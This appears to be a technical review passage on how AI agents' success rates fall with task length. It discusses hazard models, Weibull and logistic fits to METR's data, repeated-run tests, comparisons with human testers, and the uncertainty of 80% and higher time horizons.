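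The key quantity is the hazard, the rate at which agents that have succeeded so far fail at a given point in a task. Progress through the task is measured in human time, so an agent reaches minute 30 when it has done the work that takes a person half an hour. Several analysts have tried to infer from the slope whether the hazard rises or falls during a task.

### A constant hazard

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried the simplest assumption, a hazard that never changes. The agent then has the same chance of getting through any given minute, and the chances multiply. If its 50% horizon is h, its probability of completing a task of length t is

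$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

The horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of any task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Setting p to 80% and taking logarithms gives the 80% horizon:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

The horizon ratio is therefore 3.1 for every agent. (As a quick check, three stretches of work with an 80% chance each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.)

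Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The model allows subtasks of different lengths, as long as a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. If the model holds, Ord suggests, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic ones, with one parameter instead of two. He didn't run a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error, which is fair for one model. But the 50% horizons in the 2025 paper were between 4 and 6 times the 80% horizons across models, and a constant hazard gives a ratio of about 3, so the measured curves were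 consistently shallower than a constant hazard predicts.

### A hazard that falls

The Weibull curve, which Barry also tried for METR, adds a second parameter:

$$p = \exp\left(-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here s sets the time scale and κ controls how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t raised to the power κ − 1. It is constant when κ is 1, rises during the task when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. Solving for the two horizons as before gives

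$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = 3.1^{1/\kappa}$$

A ratio of 4 corresponds to a κ of 0.82, a ratio of 5 to 0.70, and a ratio of 6 to 0.63. When κ is 0.70, the hazard at minute 60 is half the hazard at minute 6.

The table compares three curves for an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon. The Weibull and logistic curves both have a horizon ratio of 5.

| Human task time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.70 | Logistic, β = 0.86 |
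|---|---|---|---|
| 12 min | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 min | 71% | 65% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |

Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026 and found κ below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, according to Zhao, and humans had a lower value. A κ of 0.6 corresponds to a horizon ratio of 6.6, and a κ of 0.9 to a ratio of 3.5.

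These fits changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life and that their hazard falls as a task goes on. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that κ had changed little as models improved. Progress had come from the other parameter, which lowers the hazard at all points of a task together.

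He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's fitted κ was similar to other agents'. He had expected it to be unusually low, because the model had a very long 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% one. The discrepancy may come from METR's original figures for this model, in which the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% one was 10.7, based on a logistic fit that still included the penalty. In Zhao's refit of the TH1.0 runs, Opus 4.5's ratio is only 4.0, which would give it a normal κ of 0.8.

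Whether the hazard rises or falls can also depend on the formula. A logistic curve with a β above 1 has a hazard that rises at first and then falls. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 on TH1.0 has a β of 1.11 and a horizon ratio of 3.5, so its hazard rises for about the first 17 minutes. A Weibull curve with the same two horizons has a κ of 0.9, so its hazard falls from the start. The two formulas disagree in this way for any horizon ratio between 3.1 and 4, and Hamilton found that they fit METR's data about equally well.

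Errors in human task times also affect κ. METR's Weibull fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon ratio of 9.9, or a κ of about 0.49. Barry's correction for noisy times lowers the ratio to 5.5 and raises κ to 0.66. The timing errors had made the hazard appear to fall much faster, even though they can't affect how an agent fails during a run.

### Constant within each task, falling on average

Ord had mentioned a more general version of this problem in a footnote in 2025. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the hazard in their averaged curve seems to fall even when it is constant within each task. He doesn't return to the point in his 2026 post, but it is the central objection in Zhao's preprint of November 2026.

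Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks of each length and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 80% on 10-minute tasks and 50% on 45-minute tasks, so its horizon ratio is 4.5, well inside METR's range.

Riskier tasks drop out of the successes early, so nearly all the successes at longer lengths are on safer tasks. Reading the averaged curve as a survival curve would therefore make the agent appear to fail less often as it works. On that reading, 27% of runs would fail in the first 15 minutes, followed by 20% of the runs still going in the next 15 minutes, then 14%, then 10%, and eventually about 4%.

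METR's logistic curve can arise in exactly this way. Let the hazard λ be constant within each task but vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that low hazards are common and high ones rare. Averaging the success rates gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h\,e^{-\lambda h}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

The right-hand side is METR's curve with β = 1 and a horizon ratio of 4. Zhao uses results that statisticians have known for decades to show that a wider spread of hazards can produce any β below 1. As an illustration, Zhao simulated tasks with constant but widely varying hazards and fitted a single Weibull curve to the outcomes. Although no task's hazard fell over time, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for leading agents.

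A shallow curve is also compatible with a rising hazard. Zhao's Weibull version of the argument lets the hazard change over time within each task and lets overall risk differ between tasks. Differences between tasks can only flatten the average curve, so a logistic curve with β = 0.8 could come from a hazard that falls slightly within each task, stays constant or rises steeply, provided the tasks differ enough. More data on single runs could not distinguish these cases, because they all predict the same success rate at every task length. If β is above 1, the hazard must rise within tasks, because averaging cannot make the curve steeper.

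This weakens Ord's reason for changing his mind. Every model could have κ below 1 because all of them attempted the same varied set of tasks.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs provide the missing information. If an agent has a constant hazard on a one-hour task, its chance of succeeding on two runs equals its chance of completing one two-hour task at the same hazard, because the total risk is the same. This is true for both safe and risky tasks, so it also holds for the average across them. In the example with two half-lives, the agent has a 45% chance of succeeding twice on a 30-minute task and the same chance of succeeding once on a one-hour task.

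If the hazard rises during a task, an agent is more likely to fail in one two-hour run than in at least one of two one-hour runs, because the second hour is riskier than the first. Succeeding in both one-hour runs is then as hard as succeeding at a single task shorter than two hours. For example, if the accumulated risk grows with the square of the task's length, the equivalent single task takes 1.4 hours. If it grows with the square root, so that the hazard falls during the task, the equivalent single task takes four hours.

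Zhao's test is therefore whether this stretch factor is above or below 2. The factor equals the one-run horizon divided by the two-run horizon, which ranged from 1.28 to 1.67 for the five of the strongest TH1.1 models listed above. Merlet Echavarría's preprint gives a similar result for four runs. Under a constant hazard, the one-run horizons would be 4 times as long as the four-run horizons, but on average they were only about 2.35 times as long.

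A consistent agent also produces a low factor. The finding that METR's runs agree more often than the success curve predicts therefore comes from the same feature of the data as Zhao's evidence for a rising hazard.

### Results on METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public releases of run data. TH1.0 contains about 41,600 runs and TH1.1 about 24,000. The two share 155 tasks, so the second release is not an independent check. The analysis included only models that had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once.

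No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard. A falling hazard is still possible, because many intervals were wide and included 2.

For stronger models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, Zhao often found intervals entirely below 2. The table counts them.

| Runs used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
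| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

The TH1.0 results in the second row are the strongest. The factors for o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are between 1.2 and 1.4, and the highest upper limit is about 1.7. Taken at face value, these numbers rule out a hazard that is constant or always falling, though they don't show that it rises at every point.

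The TH1.1 results look much less secure when the tasks are separated by the source of their human times. The intervals widen because each group has fewer tasks, but the typical factor also changes. Its median across all eligible models is 1.58 for all tasks (20 models), 1.72 for timed tasks (20 models) and 1.97 for estimated tasks (13 models). The last figure is practically a constant hazard. Both separate medians are higher than the combined one, so part of the apparent rise in hazard may come from mixing two kinds of task whose proportions change with length. Zhao mentions this explanation and errors in the human times, but can't confirm either.

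Random errors in human times would normally bias the results against Zhao's finding, because they make the success curve shallower. A given drop in success then corresponds to a larger difference in length, so the factor comes out too high. When Zhao applied Barry's noise estimates, the median factor for the stronger models fell from 1.43 to 1.35 on TH1.1 and from 1.31 to 1.27 on TH1.0. If the times contain Berkson errors instead, the original factors were correct and the adjusted ones are too low.

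### What the test has to assume

The calculation requires runs of the same task to be independent. Faults shared between runs would lower the factor, which looks like a rising hazard, so Zhao also repeated the calculation using only pairs of runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart. On TH1.1, a remaining correlation of 0.26 between runs would be enough to explain the apparent rise in hazard for one of the stronger models. For the TH1.0 models, it would take a correlation of at least 0.57, but the check for shared faults there was too imprecise to rule out 0.8.

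Zhao also assumes that tasks differ in risk by the same amount at every length and that the ordinary success curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve raises doubts about both, since it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and their model lets the spread in difficulty change with length. Most of Zhao's results held without the tasks shorter than 2 or 8 minutes, but they did not hold when a curve that could take any falling shape replaced the logistic one. Every interval then included 2, so the data no longer showed whether the true value was above or below 2.

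The hardest assumption to defend is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Nobody can check this with METR's data, because each task has only one length, but the flat stretch of the curve between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that the assumption is sometimes wrong. If the curve showed how long agents last within a task, the flat stretch would mean that agents that get through the first 2 minutes hardly ever fail in the next 28. More likely, METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its 2-minute ones.

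Without this assumption, a factor below 2 means only that, for a task of given relative difficulty, the risk of failure grows faster than the time a person needs. Errors may accumulate during the run, or a task that takes a person twice as long may tend to be more than twice as risky from the start. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both explanations.

The preprint's sole author says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The intervals don't correct for testing many models at once. Neither point weakens the central objection, which needs only the short integral above. The claim that strong agents' hazards rise is much less certain.

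### The same task at several lengths

An experimenter can avoid the assumption about length by lengthening a single task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, and every turn required the same operation, so a 50-turn task was the same as the first half of a 100-turn task.

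Sinha and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The model's accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. That left the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes in it as possible causes of the decline.

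To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make another mistake when it sees mistakes in its own past answers.

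Larger models were better at handling long tasks but no better at handling earlier errors. Models of over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but did worse when it contained them. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped because its context then included fewer of its old mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also found that reasoning let models do far more in a single turn. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while the large models without reasoning could add no more than six.

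This makes self-conditioning an unlikely explanation for Zhao's strongest results, because at least four of those five models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) are reasoning models, the kind that seemed immune. Self-conditioning would make a success curve steeper than a constant hazard does, but differences between tasks could more than cancel that effect, so METR's shallow slopes aren't evidence for or against it.

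Something similar may happen in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that errors that built on earlier errors contributed to about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

A rising error rate can have other causes even in a controlled experiment. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a single-author preprint, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. At each step the model updated a counter, added two numbers and said whether it had seen the record before. The chance of a first error in recognising repeats rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and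 its errors in the sums changed little.

Part of that rise came from harder questions. Repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could only appear late in the ledger, and the model often missed them. For repeats of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier, it did no worse in the second half. But it also reported new records as repeats 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first, so harder questions don't explain all of the rise. In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's own history. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 trials. When each message included the correct value, it recovered within two steps in all 20. The mistake persisted but didn't cause new ones, and a score for the whole task would not have distinguished this from errors that multiply.

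*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks grouped by length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. With a constant error rate, it should have succeeded on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to errors that lead to further errors. The averages don't fit that explanation. Mean success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is above the 34% or so that a constant error rate would give, and it rose slightly on very long tasks.

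The paper's figures on early failures are more informative. The model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 25% of attempts at very long ones. An agent that stops so early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the long tasks were apparently harder from the start. The paper instead takes the difference as a sign of correlated errors. To distinguish these explanations on realistic work, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

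## Slopes of human workers and of other kinds of task

Human workers have success curves too. The people METR timed on its tasks often failed, and they failed more often on longer tasks. Researchers have also plotted success against the time humans take for office work, mathematics problems and questions about videos. These comparisons help show how much of a slope is due to the agent and how much is due to the tasks.

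### The people who timed METR's tasks

METR fitted the same logistic formula to its human testers' results. The online essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (also titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*) gives the parameters. The testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowered their log-odds of success by about 0.39. That makes β about 0.56 and the horizon ratio about 12, so their 80% horizon was about 8 minutes.

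The table shows the success rates that this curve predicts, next to those for two agents from the same essay.

| Human task time | METR's human testers | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 74% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 38% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |

The human curve is the shallowest of the three, so if a shallow slope showed that a worker was inconsistent, METR's professionals would be less consistent than Opus 4.5.

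Hamilton's Weibull fits also give people a shallower slope than the models. His κ was about 0.37 for people, which implies that their 50% horizon is about 21 times their 80% horizon, compared with 3.5 to 6.6 times for leading models. With a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, the human 80% horizon would be under 5 minutes instead of 8, so the estimate depends considerably on the choice of formula.

METR doesn't treat these success rates as a fair measure of human ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* explains that many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to models. The pay scheme rewarded giving up early, and some testers lacked the expertise a task required. Giving up presumably lowered success rates most on long tasks, which would make the human curve steeper. Missing expertise can cause failures at any length, and failures on short tasks make the curve shallower.

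The human curve also pools many people, whereas an agent's curve describes one agent. Differences in skill between people flatten a pooled curve just as differences in difficulty between tasks do. Suppose each tester had a β of 0.84, the slope Barry found by fitting a single slope to all agents. By the averaging formula, skill differences alone would lower the pooled slope to 0.56 only if a tester one standard deviation above average had a horizon about ten times the average. That is a very wide spread for professionals with similar experience, so skill differences are probably only part of the explanation.

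METR does use human success rates for some other benchmarks. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, it divided the human times by the human success rate of 72%, reasoning that a task people often fail is harder than its timing suggests. Dividing by human success rates on METR's own suite would turn a 15-minute task into a 20-minute one and a 16-hour task into a 73-hour one. Every agent's curve would become shallower, even with the same results.

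### Where an agent's curve crosses the human one

The essay argues that a fixed 50% threshold is the wrong standard for human-level ability. Extending the human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so an AI system that reached 50% on them would be far better than METR's testers. The essay instead proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. The agent is more likely than a tester to succeed at tasks shorter than that.

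Both curves are straight lines in log-odds. Let a be the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and g the amount they fall with each doubling of length. The lines then meet after n doublings, where

$$n = \frac{a_{\text{agent}} - a_{\text{human}}}{g_{\text{agent}} - g_{\text{human}}}$$

and the crossing point is 2ⁿ minutes. The numerator is the agent's lead at one minute, and the denominator is how much of that lead it loses per doubling. The essay's figures for GPT-5 are 4.1 and 0.58, and those for the testers are 2.55 and 0.39. GPT-5 starts with a lead of 1.55 and loses 0.19 per doubling, so the lead lasts about eight doublings. With unrounded numbers, the crossing point is 269 minutes.

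Opus 4.5 starts with a lead of only about 0.75 but loses about 0.02 per doubling. Its lead lasts nearly 39 doublings and reaches the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. In the table, the lead stays at 0.75 and only the slope changes.

| Lead lost per doubling | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 hours |
| 0.05 | 23 days |
| 0.02 | about 370,000 years |
| 0 | never |

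If the agent and human slopes are equal, the lines are parallel, and an agent that is ahead at one task length is ahead at every length. If the agent's slope is slightly shallower, the crossing point jumps to a tiny fraction of a second, and the agent is ahead on all longer tasks. An ordinary 50% horizon becomes infinite only if the agent's slope reaches zero.

The essay's author doesn't take the 444 billion minutes literally, and concludes only that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's poorly motivated testers. If better testers could complete half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would be the 35.9 minutes mentioned earlier. The one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fall from 440 minutes to 39.4, putting it slightly ahead of Opus 4.5.

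The estimate of the agent's slope is just as uncertain. Zhao's refit of Opus 4.5 gives a steeper slope (a horizon ratio of 4.0). With that slope, and with both 50% horizons and the human slope unchanged, the curves would cross at about 19 hours.

A reader commenting on the essay suspected that the long horizon came from surprisingly poor results on much shorter tasks. The author agreed that Opus 4.5 did somewhat worse on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, though still better than the testers. Extra failures on easy tasks can push the crossing point further out, which is a serious problem for the measure.

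A commenter also disputed that agents' slopes were steadily approaching the human slope. The horizon ratios of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max varied between 3.5 and 6.8 with no obvious trend. The author replied that a regression on METR's own slopes found a trend for OpenAI's models (p-value of about 0.04). Across companies, the trend was statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was included, and that model's slope is the most in doubt.

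The same discussion raised the questions of what a 50% chance of success at a year-long task would mean for a hired worker, and whether the half of workers who failed would still fail if they had ten years. The author answered that longer tasks on METR's trend may also be harder in kind, more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a lot of routine work. If so, the human slope depends on how METR's tasks get harder as they get longer, and a collection of long but routine tasks would give people a much flatter curve.

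### An almost flat curve for everyday work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work, drawing on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to turn each one into self-contained assignments of about 150 words. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each assignment in at most 700 words.

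People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the assignment would take a worker. A rating of 7 or higher, which meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, counted as a success. The data cover 12,078 assignments and about 60,800 ratings.

Success barely depended on task length. A tenfold increase in task time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. In METR's units, β is about 0.12. The fitted curve passes 50% at roughly 100 hours and 80% at under three seconds, so the horizon ratio is about 136,000. A ratio that large mainly means that the time horizon is a poor summary of these data. The slope is 0.08 per doubling of task time, and METR considers a time horizon meaningless when most models'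 slopes fall below 0.25 per doubling, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 47.

The slope affects how automation would reach workers. If the curve is steep, progress takes models from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a narrow range of task lengths, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If it is flat, success rises a little at every length, like a tide. In their data, the leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, with similar gains at other lengths. Workers would have several years to see such changes coming, but moving to longer text-based tasks wouldn't protect them.

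METR's curves imply that agents' success rates on tasks of a given length rise fairly slowly. The agents' average slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or a β of 0.87, so an agent's 20% horizon is about 25 times its 80% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the success rate at a given task length takes about 2.7 years to rise from 20% to 80%. If they double every four months, it takes about a year and a half.

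A flat slope also makes time horizons grow very quickly. Adding δ to an agent's log-odds of success multiplies its horizon by e^(δ/β). Going from 60% to 70% success adds 0.44 to the log-odds, which multiplies the horizon by more than 40 on the everyday tasks but by only 1.7 at METR's average slope. Mertens and colleagues find that horizons double every 2.7 months, and for this reason they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

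### Why the everyday curve might be so flat

Mertens and colleagues compare their slope of 0.27 with 1.08, which they got by refitting METR's data. METR's average slope for individual agents converts to about 2.0 per tenfold increase, so the true difference may be larger. (Their 1.08 might come from fitting one curve to agents of very different ability, which would flatten it.)

Errors in the estimated task times could also flatten the everyday curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, which they consider implausible. A simple calculation suggests that much smaller errors would be enough:

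- With classical errors, the slope shrinks in proportion to the share of the variance in recorded log times that comes from real differences in length. A fourfold reduction therefore needs errors to supply three quarters of the variance.
- The recorded times run from half an hour at the 10th percentile to 25 hours at the 90th. If they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, their standard deviation is about 1.5 in natural-log time.
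- The errors would then need a standard deviation of about 1.3, which means a median error of about 2.4-fold.

The spread of recorded times must already include any timing errors. Treating those times as exact and adding new errors therefore counts the errors twice, and it gives a median error of about sixfold, close to the published figure. Barry's noise level for researchers' estimates in METR's suite implies a median error of about twofold, and survey respondents judging a fictional assignment could easily be somewhat less accurate. Timing errors might therefore explain much more of the flat slope than Mertens and colleagues allow.

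Mistaken ratings would have a similar effect. If raters got one verdict in five wrong at random, a real drop of 10 percentage points would look like a drop of 6.

Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference from METR. Slopes vary between types of job, and in about half of the 22 job families success has no statistically clear relationship with task length. But for computer and mathematical jobs, the closest to METR's tasks, the slope is 0.29, almost the same as overall. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's slope is steeper because its tasks have clearer right answers. The format of the assignments may matter too. One that would take a worker 25 hours came with a 150-word description and needed an answer of at most 700 words, so the models may not have had much more to do than on a one-hour assignment.

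### Steep curves on mathematics problems

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, found much steeper curves. They fitted METR's formula to results on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that people solve by writing short programs. For the human time, they used the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solution times.

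| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 h | 1.35 h | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4 h | 1.27 h | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.6 h | 1.30 h | 2.0 |

METR's own fit gives Opus 4.6 a ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon of 10.3. The Project Euler ratio is uncertain because only three or four problems are longer than these models' 50% horizons. The 90% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours, but even 9.3 hours, with the 80% horizon unchanged, would give a ratio of 7.3, which is below METR's 10.3.

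The problems are much more alike than METR's tasks. Each has a single numerical answer that a program can check, so problems of equal length probably differ less in difficulty.

The ratio also depends on which human times are used. The website counts from the moment it publishes a problem, so the slower solvers include people who started days later. When Holmes and Schmitt used the fifty fastest solvers instead of the five fastest, GPT-5.4's ratio rose from 3.2 to 6.2, although its results were the same. Opus 4.6's ratio stayed at about 2.5.

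### Replacing human time with difficulty for models

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) combines METR's tasks with four other collections. It fits an item response model with a slope for each task, then uses METR's human times to convert the model's difficulty estimates into minutes. For the best recent AI models, this gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 3.

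The method tends to make curves steeper. It counts a one-hour task as a four-hour task if models find it as hard as a typical four-hour task, which removes much of the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Liu and colleagues also replaced METR's repeated runs with a single result, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded at least half the time, which removes most of the disagreement between runs. The ratio of 3 is therefore closer to what agents would show on tasks of known difficulty than to what users face when they know only how long a task takes.

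Even on this scale, the slope parameter is 3.92 for METR's tasks but 1.10 for GDPval, a set of professional assignments from 44 occupations. The 80% horizon is 54 minutes on METR's tasks and 20 minutes on GDPval. Part of the difference might come from grading, since Liu and colleagues had another language model score the GDPval answers. No model in their data attempted both collections, so the comparison also depends on models that link the two through a third collection, SWE-bench.

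### When length barely matters

In 2025, METR applied its formula to existing benchmarks and found that the slope varied widely between them. As tasks took humans longer, success fell much faster on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's longer problems are also harder in other ways.

Video length had little effect on how well models answered questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Long irrelevant stretches could have hidden an effect of length, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Each doubling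 of that amount lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't take more steps to answer than one about a short video. People can also skip through a video, so its length isn't really the time a person needs to do the task. METR concluded that a time horizon isn't a useful measure for these benchmarks.

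The slope can also depend on the agent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, success depended on human time for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well on questions of every length. On METR's suite and LiveCodeBench, however, slopes stayed similar as models improved. Mertens and colleagues found the same for everyday work, where the slope was 0.27 for older leading models and 0.28 for newer ones.

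### How much belongs to the tasks

| Tasks and who attempted them | β | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Project Euler, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Project Euler, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| METR's suite, average agent | 0.87 | 5 |
| METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 10.3 |
| METR's suite, human testers | 0.56 | 12 |
| Everyday work, 41 models together | 0.12 | about 136,000 |

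A slope's size seems to depend mostly on the task collection. Opus 4.6's ratio differs between METR's suite and Project Euler by about as much as the ratios of the most different agents within METR's suite, and the ratio for everyday work is even further from that on METR's suite. The collection determines how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, how accurate the human times are, how reliably graders recognise success, and whether longer tasks require more work from the agent.

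An agent's effect on the slope can be seen only by comparing it with other agents on the same tasks, using the same human times and fitting method. Barry's test of a shared slope showed that this effect is hard to detect on METR's suite. The GPQA results suggest that it exists on some collections, but a strong model can get a shallow curve there simply by answering the long questions nearly as well as the short ones.

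## Why estimates at high success thresholds are less certain

Every horizon except the 50% one depends on the slope as well as the midpoint of the curve. If the fitted slope is slightly wrong, the 80% horizon is somewhat wrong and the 99% horizon can be wrong by a large factor. For the strongest models, however, the 50% horizon may be less certain than the 80% one.

### Where the error comes from

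Suppose a fitted curve overstates the log-odds of success by 0.3, and the log-odds fall by 0.6 for each unit of natural-log time. The curve then crosses its threshold 0.5 units too late, which makes the horizon about 65% too long. If the curve were twice as steep, the same error would make the horizon 28% too long.

The size of the error in the log-odds depends on how informative the runs are. In a logistic fit, a run contributes information p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. A run with an even chance contributes 0.25, one at 80% contributes 0.16, and one at 99% contributes about 0.01. Three quantities summarise the data:

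- W is the total information from all runs.
- m is the average log task time, weighted by information, so it marks the task length around which the data are most informative.
- S is the spread of the information, meaning the sum of squared distances from m with the same weights.

The standard error of a horizon on the log scale is then approximately

$$\text{SE}(\ln t_p) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{W} + \frac{(\ln t_p - m)^2}{S}}$$

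The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the curve's height at m. The second comes from the slope, whose standard error is 1/√S. A small change in slope hardly moves the line near m but moves it a lot far from m, so the error grows with the horizon's distance from m. If we knew the slope exactly, the second term would vanish and the 99% horizon would be as certain, in ratio terms, as the 50% one.

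A shallow curve widens the interval at every threshold through the factor 1/β. Halving β while keeping W and S the same more than doubles the error at 80%, because the 80% horizon also moves further from m. In practice, a shallow curve has more tasks in its informative range, which partly compensates. If tasks are spread evenly in log time on both sides of the 50% horizon, halving β multiplies the error by about 1.4.

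### One agent at four thresholds

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, so its horizon ratio is 5. Let W be 15, S be 67 and m be the logarithm of 60 minutes. These values give a 50% interval about as wide as METR's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1.1. The 80% horizon is 1.61 log units below m, so its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{0.86}\sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1.61^2}{67}} \approx 0.38$$

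A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is a factor of about 2.1.

| Threshold | Horizon | Standard error of log horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 0.30 | 33 to 108 min | 3.2 |
| 80% | 12 min | 0.38 | 5.7 to 25 min | 4.4 |
| 95% | 2 min | 0.57 | 38 s to 6 min | 9.4 |
| 99% | 17 s | 0.82 | 3.5 to 85 s | 25 |

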